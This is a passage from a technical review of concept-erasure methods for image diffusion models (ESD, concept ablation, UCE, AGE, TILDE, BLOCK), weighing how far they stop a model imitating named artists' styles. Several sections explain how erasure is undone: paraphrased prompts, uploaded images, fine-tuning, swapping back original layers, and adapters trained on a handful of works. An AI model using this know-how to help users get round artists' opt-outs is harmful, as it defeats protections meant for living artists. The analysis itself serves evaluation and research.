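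ESD-u changes layers that operate regardless of the prompt, so a change that keeps swirling brushstrokes out of a "Van Gogh" picture can keep them out of any picture. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, parts of it also disappeared from pictures in the styles of many other artists. They recommend ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for nudity, which a developer would want to remove even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

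The nudity results show how much ESD-x depends on the prompt. The benchmark prompts do not explicitly ask for nudity. Classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images in the sexual category as inappropriate. With η = 3, ESD-u reduced this to 12%, but ESD-x only to 23%. An artist's style may not behave like nudity, but prompts that describe a style without naming the artist are similarly indirect, so ESD-x probably would not do much better on them.

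Even within cross-attention, the link between an artist's name and style is spread across several layers. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, took an unedited model, replaced one of its 16 cross-attention layers at a time with the matching layer from an erased model, and measured how much each replacement weakened the erased concept. For artists' styles, the most important layer accounted for about 21% of the combined effect and the top five for 66%. For celebrities, the top layer alone accounted for 72%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary concept erasure is poorly suited to style.

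The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The figure for celebrities comes from a face detector and the figure for styles from CLIP scores, so the two percentages are not really comparable. Ordinary objects, also measured with CLIP, had a top layer at 26%, not far from the figure for styles. The results do suggest that a developer has to change many layers to remove a style, as ESD-x does.

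### The artist study

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using five targets that people had reported Stable Diffusion imitating: Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They describe the targets as modern artists and artistic topics. Kinkade died in 2012 and *Ajin* is a manga series, so only three are individual artists who were working at the time.

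For each target, the researchers collected 40 real pictures through Google Image Search and wrote 40 simple prompts, such as "Art by" followed by the name. They also collected works by a similar human artist, such as Kirbi Fagan for McKernan and Feng Zhu for Edlin. The 13 participants each gave about 170 responses, rating from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as the five real works shown beside it.

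The researchers compared ESD-x with two methods that act during image generation and leave the model's weights unchanged. The first is a negative prompt, a second prompt that the sampler steers away from, which in this case was the artist's name. The second, Safe Latent Diffusion, adds a similar push away from a chosen concept. It was designed to avoid unsafe content, so the researchers replaced its usual list of unsafe terms with the artist's name.

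| Picture shown beside the five real works | Average rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Another real work by the target | 3.85 | ±0.15 |
| Imitation from the unedited model | 3.21 | ±0.15 |
| Real work by a similar human artist | 3.16 | ±0.18 |
| Imitation with a negative prompt | 2.22 | ±0.16 |
| Imitation with Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 | ±0.14 |
| Imitation after ESD-x | 1.12 | ±0.06 |

Participants rated the unedited imitations about as highly as real pictures by similar artists, which supports the complaint that the model had learned these styles. They were not very sure about the genuine works either. After erasure with ESD-x, nearly every rating must have been a 1.

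This is good evidence that the artist's name no longer produced the style, but weaker evidence that the model had lost the style, because every prompt contained the name that ESD-x had been trained on. ESD-x also scored far below a similar human artist, whose pictures scored 3.16. One might expect this from a method that pushes past neutral, but a picture can also look unlike an artist's work because it is badly drawn, and the participants did not rate quality separately. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) later found that ESD erased styles relatively strongly but significantly reduced the quality of the pictures.

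The study had only 13 participants and averaged the results for all five targets, so it cannot show how well ESD-x worked for any one living artist. A later test of McKernan alone got a very different result. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) also used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the style of each picture. GPT-5 recognised McKernan's style in 80% of pictures from the unedited model, 81% after ESD-x and 100% after ESD-u. On these figures, ESD either failed to reduce the imitation of McKernan's style or increased it.

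ESD-u probably didn't make the imitations more faithful. The paper doesn't give GPT-5's instructions, and a classifier choosing from a short list of artists, for instance, might pick McKernan for a picture that few people would mistake for McKernan's work. Shi and colleagues were also testing their own method, which did better, at 55%. The human ratings seem more trustworthy on whether people still see the resemblance, but somebody should repeat them with more participants and separate results for each artist.

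### Undoing the erasure

The ESD paper claims in its abstract that the erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but says in the main text only that users cannot circumvent it easily.

The claim makes sense when ESD is compared with earlier safeguards. The first public Stable Diffusion included a filter for unsafe images, but users could switch it off because the code was public. They can also switch off a negative prompt or Safe Latent Diffusion. ESD changes the model itself, so there is no filter to switch off, and anyone who downloads the modified model and types the artist's name gets the altered behaviour.

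But people who have the weights can do more than type the artist's name. If the original model is public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, they can ignore the erased version. They could also restore a model erased with ESD-x exactly by copying back the original cross-attention layers, since ESD-x changes no others. Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of swap in the opposite direction. The claim can hold only for a model whose unedited weights never became public, and even then the design of ESD-x leaves other ways around the erasure.

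One is to use different words. Gandikota and colleagues tested this with a landmark instead of a style. They erased five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted each erased model with "Eiffel Tower". The original model had drawn the tower in 79 of 100 pictures, and the erased models still drew it in 38 on average. The researchers report similar results when they erased the name and prompted with the paraphrases. They reasonably take this as a sign that ESD responds to meaning and not just to particular words, though the erasure was only partial.

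An artist's style would probably be harder to cover in this way. The Eiffel Tower is one object, and most descriptions of it apply to nothing else. "Epic fantasy landscape with golden light" describes many of Rutkowski's paintings, but also thousands of pictures by other people. Unless erasing his name also weakened that phrase, people could still use it to imitate him, but weakening it would make the model worse at other fantasy painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues chose ESD-x for artists because it limits the damage to other styles, but it also leaves people largely able to imitate an artist by describing the style without the name.

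Many programs also let the user supply an image along with the prompt for the model to rework. ESD-x changes how the model responds to words, but the image's colours and brushwork enter the process without going through words. *ForceForget* (2026) tested several methods for erasing nudity in this setting, and most had removal rates below 30% when the starting image contained nudity.

Fine-tuning is one of the most common things people do with a downloaded model, and it can reverse the erasure without anyone intending it. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. A detector recognised the erased celebrities in 14.4% of pictures before the fine-tuning and 95.0% afterwards. For objects the figure rose from 19.2% to 99.0%. The increase was sometimes smaller, as with Iron Man, which went from 0%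 to 10%. The problem got worse as they erased more celebrities or objects at once, which matters to a company with a long list of artists to remove. They did not test artists' styles, so the percentages may be different for a painter.

Users can also deliberately fine-tune a model on an artist's work. *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) describes a user who did this with the illustrator Hollie Mengert's work. Failures that require no pictures by the artist are more revealing.

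Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, two members of the original ESD team, have since helped to revise the claim. They co-wrote Lu and colleagues' 2025 paper, which classes both ESD-x and ESD-u as methods that steer the model away from a concept without suppressing it. In the paper's tests on objects and three famous artists' styles, erased concepts often came back when the model was given specially optimised prompts or partly finished pictures.

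ESD makes more sense for a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. Users there cannot swap layers or fine-tune the model unless the company lets them, so their main way around the erasure is to describe the style or upload an example. The company could also refuse prompts that contain the artist's name, which is simpler and doesn't damage the model. But ESD also has some effect on prompts that refer to the artist in other words, which a list of blocked names would miss.

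## Erasing by substitution: concept ablation and later methods

ESD trains a model to move away from an artist's name but doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) describes concept ablation, in which the developer chooses a replacement, called the anchor concept. The developer then trains the model to treat the artist's name as if it were the anchor. For a style, the anchor is usually a broad term such as "painting", so a user who asks for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh should get an ordinary painting of olive trees.

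Kumari and colleagues present the method as a way to honour opt-outs without retraining, and say every creator should be able to opt out at any time, for any image. As with ESD, though, artists can opt out only of being imitated when a prompt names them, not of having their work used in training.

### From two distributions to two predictions

Let c be an anchor prompt, such as "painting of olive trees", and let c* be the same prompt with "in the style of Van Gogh" added. Each picture comes from a series of latents, from z_T (pure noise) to z₀ (clean). The edited model, when given c*, should produce each possible series with the same probability as the original model does when given c. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. Concept ablation therefore tries to minimise:

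KL( p(z₀…z_T | c) ‖ p_new(z₀…z_T | c*) )

The probability of a whole series is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise cancels because it has the same distribution in both models. This leaves one term for each denoising step:

Σₜ E log [ p(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c) / p_new(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c*) ]

At each step, the model draws the next latent from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The mean depends on the current latent and the predicted noise. When two normal distributions have the same spread, the KL divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their means. Both models start the step from the same zₜ, so their means can differ only because of the predicted noise. The objective becomes:

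loss = E wₜ ‖ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂_new(zₜ, t, c*)‖²

Here wₜ is a weight that depends on the time step. To match the two distributions, the developer only has to make the noise prediction for the artist's name equal the prediction for the anchor.

Computing this loss exactly would require the original model to generate every half-finished latent, which would be slow, and to stay in memory beside the new one. Kumari and colleagues instead generate finished pictures from the anchor prompts once and add noise to them, as in ordinary training. They also let the model being trained make both predictions, but apply a stop-gradient to the anchor prediction so that training treats it as fixed. Without the stop-gradient, training could reduce the loss by making ordinary paintings look more like Van Gogh's.

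The second shortcut assumes that the model's response to the anchor hardly changes during training. This is risky when the erased phrase contains the anchor, as "Grumpy Cat" (a cat famous on the internet) contains "cat". In that case the researchers add the ordinary training loss on anchor pictures to keep the response from changing.

In the ESD example, the empty-prompt prediction was 0.20 and the guidance strength was 7.5. Suppose the original model predicts 0.30 for "painting". Concept ablation trains the prediction for the artist's name down from 0.50 to 0.30, so the guided prediction becomes 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.95, the same as for the prompt "painting". The model therefore produces an ordinary painting, whereas ESD's guided prediction of −2.05 pushes the picture in the opposite direction from the artist's style.

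Kumari and colleagues also tried a simpler, noise-based variant. It pairs a prompt naming the artist with a picture generated from the anchor prompt, as if the caption were correct, and trains on the pair in the usual way:

loss = E wₜ ‖ε − ε̂_new(zₜ, t, c*)‖²

The target is now the random noise ε that the program added to the picture. In principle this teaches the model the same thing, because the best prediction for a given latent is the average of the noise that could have produced it. But each training example gives only one random sample of that noise, while the main method uses the model's own estimate of the average. This probably explains why the main method learned faster in the researchers' tests, with results as good or better.

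### The training pictures and the weights

To erase a style, Kumari and colleagues collected 200 captions close in meaning to "painting" and had the original model generate 1,000 pictures from them. They then added the artist's name to the captions, using "in the style of" or a similar phrase. As with ESD, the developer needs no real work by the artist. In tests on Grumpy Cat, 200 pictures worked only slightly less well than 1,000, and 10,000 worked no better.

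This training set consists of ordinary paintings with noise added, whereas ESD trains on half-finished pictures generated using the artist's name. Concept ablation therefore gives the model little training in correcting a picture that already looks like the artist's work. Kumari and colleagues also tested a version that trains on pictures in the artist's style, which corresponds roughly to reversing the KL divergence. This version did marginally better on styles but worse on objects and characters. For Van Gogh, it also removed famous paintings that the standard version had left intact.

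The researchers compared training three sets of weights: the word embeddings at the input of the text encoder, the cross-attention weights that compute keys and values, and the whole denoising network. Training only the embeddings worked about as well as training cross-attention, and sometimes better, but the erased concept came back if the user slightly misspelled its name.

This weakness arises because a misspelled name usually splits into different word fragments, whose embeddings the training never changed. The text encoder was trained on many misspellings, though, and can still turn these fragments into something close to its usual output for the artist. Cross-attention uses that output, so changing the cross-attention layers also affects other inputs that produce similar output. In the tests, training cross-attention affected neighbouring concepts slightly more but still worked on misspelled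 names.

### Four painters, one of them living

Kumari and colleagues erased the styles of Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski (the only one still alive) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 200 pictures for each erased style from ten prompts and used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched the artist's name, and how often they matched it better than they matched the anchor. Both measures fell, and the styles of related artists changed little. A single model with all four styles erased gave similar results.

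This is decent evidence for famous painters but weak evidence for Rutkowski. The scores are averages over all four painters, so a poor result for one could go unnoticed. Choosing between "Greg Rutkowski" and "painting" is also easier than judging whether the picture still looks like Rutkowski's work or like that of some other fantasy painter, which is what an artist would care about. CLIP is unreliable for that judgment, as Verma and colleagues warned, and the study had no human ratings like those in the ESD study. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) later repeated the Van Gogh experiment with "Painting" as the anchor, again using CLIP scores.

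Kumari and colleagues found that after they erased Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced *The Starry Night*. They could remove the painting by erasing its title as well, but a developer has to discover such prompts before erasing them. For a living illustrator, the equivalent might be the name of a game or book series that the artist worked on. Erasing Van Gogh's style also did some damage to Monet's. The researchers say that anyone with the weights can teach the model an erased style again, and they don't rule out that someone without the weights could find a prompt that recovers it.

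### Solving for the new weights

Three members of the ESD team later developed a method that needs no training pictures. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, known as UCE, which calculates the new cross-attention weights directly. Cross-attention computes each key and value by multiplying a text vector by a matrix of weights, W. If the new W gives the same output for "Kelly McKernan" as the original gave for "art", the rest of the network receives the information for "art".

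UCE needs a list of names to erase, with text vectors cᵢ and anchor vectors aᵢ, and a list of names to keep, with vectors cⱼ. It chooses the W that minimises:

Σ_erase ‖W cᵢ − W_old aᵢ‖² + Σ_keep ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_erase W_old aᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_keep W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ) (Σ_erase cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_keep cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A one-dimensional example shows how the two lists can conflict. Suppose the artist's name has the text vector 1 and produces the value 0.50, which should become 0.30. A similar artist's name has the vector 0.8 and produces 0.40, which should stay the same. The formula gives W = (0.30 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.64) ≈ 0.38. The erased name now produces 0.38, still well above its target, and the other artist's value has dropped to 0.30. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which is usually enough to separate two names,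 but separating them becomes harder as the lists grow or when the names have similar vectors.

Gandikota and colleagues found that listing artists to keep also reduced the damage to artists on neither the keep list nor the erase list. They tested UCE on 1,000 artists, erasing some and keeping the rest. With 100 erased, the model's pictures of everyday scenes were almost as good as the original model's, with an FID of 15.1 against 14.5. With 500 erased, the FID was 72.4 and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also found that UCE had corrupted the model by the time 500 artists had been erased. The paper's own method changes layers of the text encoder so that artists' names act like "art", and it reports successfully erasing 1,000 styles.

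A company would probably receive erasure requests a few at a time. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, found that UCE's results got much worse when they erased up to ten styles one after another, because each edit built on the errors of the last. A developer can avoid some of this by keeping the original weights and, after each request, recomputing the edit from them for all the styles requested so far.

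### Choosing the anchor

Concept ablation and UCE let the developer choose the anchor, but an anchor like "painting" or "art" is not really neutral, because it stands for whatever the model has learned to draw for that word. If someone asks for a dragon in Rutkowski's style, the anchor "fantasy illustration" would give them something closer to what they wanted than "painting" would. But the model may have learned a good deal about fantasy illustration from Rutkowski's pictures, so that anchor could leave much of his style in place.

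Kumari and colleagues replaced Grumpy Cat with either "British Shorthair cat" or "Felidae", found that both worked, and concluded that the choice of anchor made little difference. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* and found that the anchor matters a lot. They used 25 kinds of object in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. In each group they erased one object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven different anchors, and used an image classifier to check what the model could still generate.

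- A synonym caused the least damage to other objects but also erased the target least well.
- Unrelated objects and an empty prompt did more damage to objects similar to the erased one.
- A broader category, such as "dog" for an English springer spaniel, also damaged similar objects and made the erasure slightly weaker.
- A close relative that was not a synonym, such as another breed of spaniel, consistently preserved the other objects best.

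Kumari and colleagues recommend broad categories as anchors for styles. The findings on objects suggest that "painting" may be a poor anchor, though a style has less definite neighbours than a breed of dog.

Bui and colleagues then built a method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), that searches for the anchor during training. With e for the erased name and a for the anchor, and the latent and time step left out, the objective is:

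min over weights, max over a: ‖ε̂_new(e) − ε̂(a)‖² + λ‖ε̂_new(a) − ε̂(a)‖²

The program alternates between changing the anchor to make this total larger and changing the weights to make it smaller. The first term is large when the anchor produces something different from the erased name, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit has altered the model's response to the anchor, which usually happens when the anchor is closely related to the erased name. The search therefore tends to find related concepts that are not synonyms, and training then repairs the damage to them. The anchor can combine several concepts from the 100 in a chosen vocabulary whose text vectors are closest to that of the erased name.

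The gain was large for objects. After Bui and colleagues used AGE to erase five kinds of object, a classifier still listed the correct object among its top five guesses in 95.6% of pictures of five other kinds. The figure for the next-best method, an earlier one from the same group, was 79.9%.

The gain was much smaller for styles. The researchers erased the same five targets as the ESD study. Pictures prompted with the erased names had an average CLIP score of 22.44 with AGE and 21.57 with the earlier method, where lower means better erasure. For the names they meant to keep, the scores were 30.45 and 30.13, where higher is better. AGE preserved other styles slightly better but erased the targets slightly less well. It's hard to tell whether people would notice these differences, because the researchers say they had no reliable detector of artistic style and decided against human ratings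 as expensive and easily biased.

Adaptive anchors also raise a problem for styles that they don't raise for objects such as spaniels, because the closest match to one artist's style is often another artist's style. If the vocabulary includes artists' names, the search could choose another living painter as the anchor. In carrying out Rutkowski's request, the developer would then redirect his imitators to that painter's style. A developer could prevent this by removing artists' names from the vocabulary, but might then lose some of the benefit of a close anchor.

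Later papers continue to address the choice of anchor. *SELECT* (2025) also concludes that the anchor affects how well an erasure method separates the target from its neighbours, and it selects an anchor automatically before erasure starts. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) applies a combined push and pull to the model's cross-attention.

### TILDE: erasing without an anchor

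*TILDE*, from July 2026, removes the need to choose an anchor. Its starting point is that the new model should behave as much like the old one as possible while rarely drawing the unwanted style. Let y be a prompt, x a picture, and E(x) a score, called an energy, that is high when the picture shows the style. Among all models whose average energy is below some limit, the method looks for the one with the smallest average KL divergence from the original. The solution is:

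p_new(x | y) = p_old(x | y) · exp(−βE(x)) / Z(y)

The number β sets the strength of the erasure, and Z(y) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Suppose that for some prompt the original model draws the artist's style 50% of the time, a watercolour 30% and a pencil drawing 20%. If βE is 3 for the artist's style and 0 for the others, the new probabilities are about 5%, 57% and 38%. Watercolours are still one and a half times as common as pencil drawings. So the edited model replaces the style with whatever else the original model would have drawn for the same prompt, in the same proportions.

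Unlike ESD, which judges resemblance to the artist's work from the image model's own predictions, *TILDE* uses CLIP. It takes the average similarity s(x) between the picture and a few descriptions such as "Van Gogh style", and compares it with a threshold τ:

E(x) = 0 if s(x) ≤ τ, and λ(exp(α(s(x) − τ)) − 1) otherwise

In this practical version, λ includes the strength β, and α controls how steeply the penalty rises. Pictures below the threshold have no penalty. The threshold was essential. When the researchers erased the cartoon character Pikachu without it, accuracy on related concepts fell to 8%, compared with 76% for the full method.

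To produce the model that the formula describes, *TILDE* trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged. At each step of generation, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like and calculates that picture's energy. Training changes the adapter's prediction in the direction that lowers the energy if it is above zero, and otherwise teaches the adapter to stay close to the original model. A second small network learns to correct for errors in the early estimates, when the picture is still mostly noise.

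In the main experiments, the researchers erased cartoon style, Van Gogh and Monet separately from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and asked a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, whether each style was present. The averages were:

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Accuracy on related styles | Accuracy on general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 55% | 81% | 84% |
| ESD-x | 70% | 71% | 82% |
| UCE | 29% | 93% | 87% |
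| Concept ablation | 86% | 72% | 87% |
| TILDE | 88% | 76% | 84% |

*TILDE* also had the best FADE score, which measures closeness to a retain-only model. Its lead of two percentage points over concept ablation amounts to about ten pictures out of 480, at 160 per style, and could easily be chance. It is more surprising that concept ablation, a 2023 method, did so well and that UCE did so badly, with about seven in ten pictures still showing the style.

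None of the three styles belongs to a living artist, and the method may work less well for living artists because it depends on CLIP. If CLIP's training data included little of an illustrator's work, the energy may stay at zero even for good imitations. If CLIP can't distinguish the illustrator from similar painters, the method may penalise those painters' styles too. *TILDE* acknowledges that ambiguous concepts may need a better detector. The formula applies to every prompt, but training uses just 30 prompts about the erased concept, so the model isn't trained directly on prompts that describe the style without naming it.

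### FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

Most of these results come from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022. Newer open models work differently. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, use a transformer instead of the older U-Net and flow matching instead of noise prediction.

In flow matching, a noisy latent lies on a straight line between the clean latent and the noise:

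zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The network predicts the velocity along this line, v = ε − z₀, which can be converted to noise with ε = zₜ + (1 − t)v. For the same latent, the difference between two noise predictions is therefore (1 − t) times the difference between two velocity predictions, so a developer can put velocities into the formulas for ESD and concept ablation. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) says that ESD is incompatible with FLUX because it works on predicted noise, but other researchers have run both methods on FLUX.

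The transformer is a bigger obstacle for methods that edit cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3 processes the text and the picture together in shared attention layers, so the developer has to make the edit elsewhere. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) credits EraseAnything, a method that trains LoRA adapters, with bringing erasure techniques from older diffusion models to FLUX.

Concept ablation does work on FLUX for objects. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports tests that erased three kinds of object at a time, in ten combinations. After concept ablation, the erased objects were still recognisable in at most 7% of pictures, compared with up to 68% after ESD, but in some combinations accuracy on other objects fell as low as 24%. In tests reported in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, UCE also removed most objects from FLUX but left traces of some, such as churches.

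The evidence on styles is weaker than it looks. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) tested five methods on Van Gogh's style in FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the model, with 50 prompts. A style classifier almost never recognised Van Gogh afterwards. The rate was 0.04 for ESD and zero for the paper's own method. But the table gives no rate for the unedited model, and Su and colleagues found that artists' names often have little effect on unedited FLUX. The low rates may also be partly due to a poor classifier, which would make any erasure method seem to work. Kumar and colleagues tested a different style classifier, trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it correctly identified the style in only 2% of pictures from unedited FLUX and 4% from unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5.

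Kumar and colleagues used a general vision-language model, LLaVA, as the judge instead, and checked it against two human raters. Its answers matched theirs on 84 of the 89 pictures where both raters saw the intended style. The study covered ten styles, mostly broad ones such as Cubism and watercolour, with Van Gogh as the only named painter. The study's method, BLOCK, replaces a layer between the text encoder and the rest of the model. The new layer splits the text information into separate features, and the developer redirects the features for the unwanted style so that they act like an empty prompt, which serves as the anchor.

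LLaVA recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of pictures from unedited FLUX. The unedited model would therefore have an unlearning accuracy of about 68%, compared with 67% for UCE and 89% for BLOCK. On these numbers, UCE had no measurable effect on styles in FLUX. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the unedited model would have scored about 38%, while UCE scored 62% and BLOCK scored 70%. These comparisons are rough, because accuracy on the styles that BLOCK was supposed to keep was a few points higher than for the unedited models.

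BLOCK also did less well on styles missing from the prompts used to train its new layer. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it removed these styles 53% of the time, compared with 71% for styles in those prompts. A developer could add a living artist's name to the prompts after receiving a request, but would have to retrain the layer. The edit can't be permanent for FLUX.1-dev or Stable Diffusion 3.5, because their original weights are public, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as permanent even for people who have the weights.

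## The case that neither approach protects a style

Data exclusion and concept erasure both limit what a model can draw when its developer releases it, but neither stops a user from giving the model an artist's pictures afterwards. On a third view, neither can protect a style, because a capable image model can learn one from a few examples whatever the developer removed.

This view depends on what a style is made of. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* analyzes about 91,000 paintings from the online collection WikiArt to find what distinguishes 372 artists. The researchers used CLIP to tag each painting with descriptions such as "oil painting", "simple colors" or "sharp angles". Single tags applied to many artists, but the researchers found combinations of tags that set each artist's work apart.

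A style can therefore be distinctive even though each of its parts is common. If a developer leaves out Rutkowski's paintings, the training data still contain other people's dragons, mist and golden light, and the model learns to draw them. The model also keeps these parts if the developer erases his name after training. Either way, someone who wants his style only has to teach the model how the parts go together.

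### A model trained on almost no art

Ren and colleagues tested whether a model needs plenty of other people's paintings before it can learn a painter's style from a few examples. They trained their model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, almost entirely on photographs. They started from SA-1B, a collection of camera images that a vision-language model had captioned, and kept 9.11 million pictures after filtering.

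Even after filtering, about 72 in every 10,000 pictures contained artwork, or roughly 65,000 in all. Most of this art was sculptures, installations and logos that happened to be in a photograph. The hand-checked sample of 10,000 pictures included three drawings and no paintings. If the sample is typical, the whole collection contains about 2,700 drawings, and it could contain up to about 2,700 paintings even though none appeared in the sample. "Almost no art" is therefore more accurate than "no art", but Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on thousands of times as much art.

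The text encoder was trained without images, so it could not link a painter's name to a visual style. Ren and colleagues also used textual inversion to check whether Blank Canvas Diffusion had learned about painting despite the filtering. Without changing the model's weights, this technique searches for a new input vector, in effect an invented word, that makes the model reproduce a set of example pictures. It should succeed only if the model can already generate something close to them. Using Van Gogh's paintings as examples, the search recovered his style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not from Blank Canvas Diffusion. This suggests that the filtering had worked, though a failed search for one painter doesn't prove that the model had learned nothing about painting.

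The model was mediocre as a general image generator. On test pictures from its own collection, it had an FID of 12.12, better than CommonCanvas at 13.66 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 17.74, but this test favours a model trained on the same kind of picture. On COCO, its FID was 23.60, nearly twice that of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and nearly three times that of CommonCanvas. Its CLIP score on COCO was 0.23, compared with 0.27 for both others.

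### Adding a painter

To teach the model a style, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter. For a layer with weight matrix W, an adapter adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W_new = W + αBA

Training changes only A and B, and α sets how strongly the adapter acts.

Each painting needs a caption c that describes its content, such as "people walking along a riverside path". A second caption, c*, adds "in the style of V* art", where V* is a meaningless token that the model has not learned to associate with anything. The adapter then learns from two losses:

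style loss = ‖ε̂_new(zₜ, t, c*) − ε‖²

content loss = ‖ε̂_new(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The style loss is the ordinary training loss. It teaches the adapted model to remove noise from the painting when the caption contains the new token. The content loss penalises any difference between the adapted model and the original when the token is missing. Without it, the adapter could reduce the style loss by making every riverside path look painted, whether or not the user asked for the style. Ren and colleagues added the two losses, giving the content loss a weight of 50.

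The content loss also raised average style similarity, from 0.14 to 0.29 in a test on repainting existing pictures. The researchers think it helps the model separate art from photographs.

They trained adapters for 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings for each artist and about 22 on average. Nearly all of the artists are dead and famous, including Monet, Klimt, Picasso and Lichtenstein.

### How close the imitations came

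The main automatic measure was the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD). Zhang and colleagues explain that it represents a style through the interaction of colour, texture, shape and other features. Ren and colleagues used it to compare each generated picture with the artist's selected paintings, then averaged the scores. Blank Canvas Diffusion with its adapters scored 0.34. Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artists' names, scored 0.22, although its pictures matched the content of the prompts slightly better.

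People agreed with the automatic measure. The researchers showed participants three works by an artist and asked which of two generated pictures matched the style better. After excluding people who answered too quickly or failed a check question, they had 2,242 responses from 42 participants across all their comparisons. Participants chose Blank Canvas Diffusion's picture 76.2% of the time when the other picture came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name.

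This comparison favours the adapter, which was trained on paintings the researchers had chosen for each artist to be consistent in colour, brushwork and content. Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name, and "Picasso" could mean any period of his career. The CSD scores also seem to use the chosen paintings as the standard.

Giving both models an adapter makes the test fairer. When Ren and colleagues did this for the repainting task, participants preferred Blank Canvas Diffusion 52.6% of the time, which is close to even. Once both models had examples of the artist's work, the roughly 191 million artworks in Stable Diffusion's training data made little difference to how well people thought its images matched the style. This is better evidence for the third view than the 76.2% figure.

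Blank Canvas Diffusion clearly lost one comparison, in which participants chose it only 31.5% of the time over StyleAligned applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. StyleAligned copies the style of a single reference picture during generation, without any training. Its CSD score was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on Blank Canvas Diffusion, so it relies on a model already trained on a lot of art. Removing nearly all art from the training data therefore did block one easy way to copy a style. A developer who leaves out a single painter would probably not get this benefit, because the model would still be trained on everyone else's art.

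Only one test involved an artist who could judge the results himself, the painter Alan Kenny. With his permission, Ren and colleagues trained an adapter on 11 of his works and interviewed him about the pictures it produced. He said that if they appeared online, people who knew his work would take them for his. He recognised his gradations of landscape and shape but thought the composition was weak. This was an interview, not a blind test, but it is more informative about the risk to a working artist than another score for Monet.

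It is less clear how a model that had seen so little art could do this. The researchers used an attribution method to estimate which training pictures had most influenced a few of the results. The top five for a Picasso-style picture were all Picasso's paintings, but the top matches for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein were photographs. The method is approximate, but the result fits the idea that a model already learns much of what it needs from photographs, such as how to handle colour and outline.

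Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, had already produced painterly pictures from photographs alone. In one of their methods, one network paints a photograph with a limited number of brushstrokes, and a second network tries to reconstruct the photograph from the painting. The limit forces the first network to simplify, which gives the picture a painted look. Abrahamsen and Yao were trying to invent styles rather than match an existing artist's, so their work supports only the weaker claim that a program can produce a painted look without having seen paintings.

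Ren and colleagues conclude that developers could build art generators from opt-in examples, without first taking millions of artworks. But they also conclude that if a few pictures are enough to copy a style, restricting the training data "may be insufficient to protect artistic styles".

The same reasoning applies to erasure. A version of Stable Diffusion with one artist's style erased has still learned from far more art than Blank Canvas Diffusion, so it should be no harder to teach the style. Erased styles do come back after further training.

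### Fewer pictures and less work

Shan and colleagues put the number of works needed to copy a style at about 20. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single artwork is now enough.

Training an adapter used to be inconvenient for people in a hurry. They could instead give an unchanged model a reference picture, but the results were usually worse. *StyleProtect* (2025) gives an example in which a fine-tuned model reproduced Monet's style more faithfully and consistently than a model given only a reference painting.

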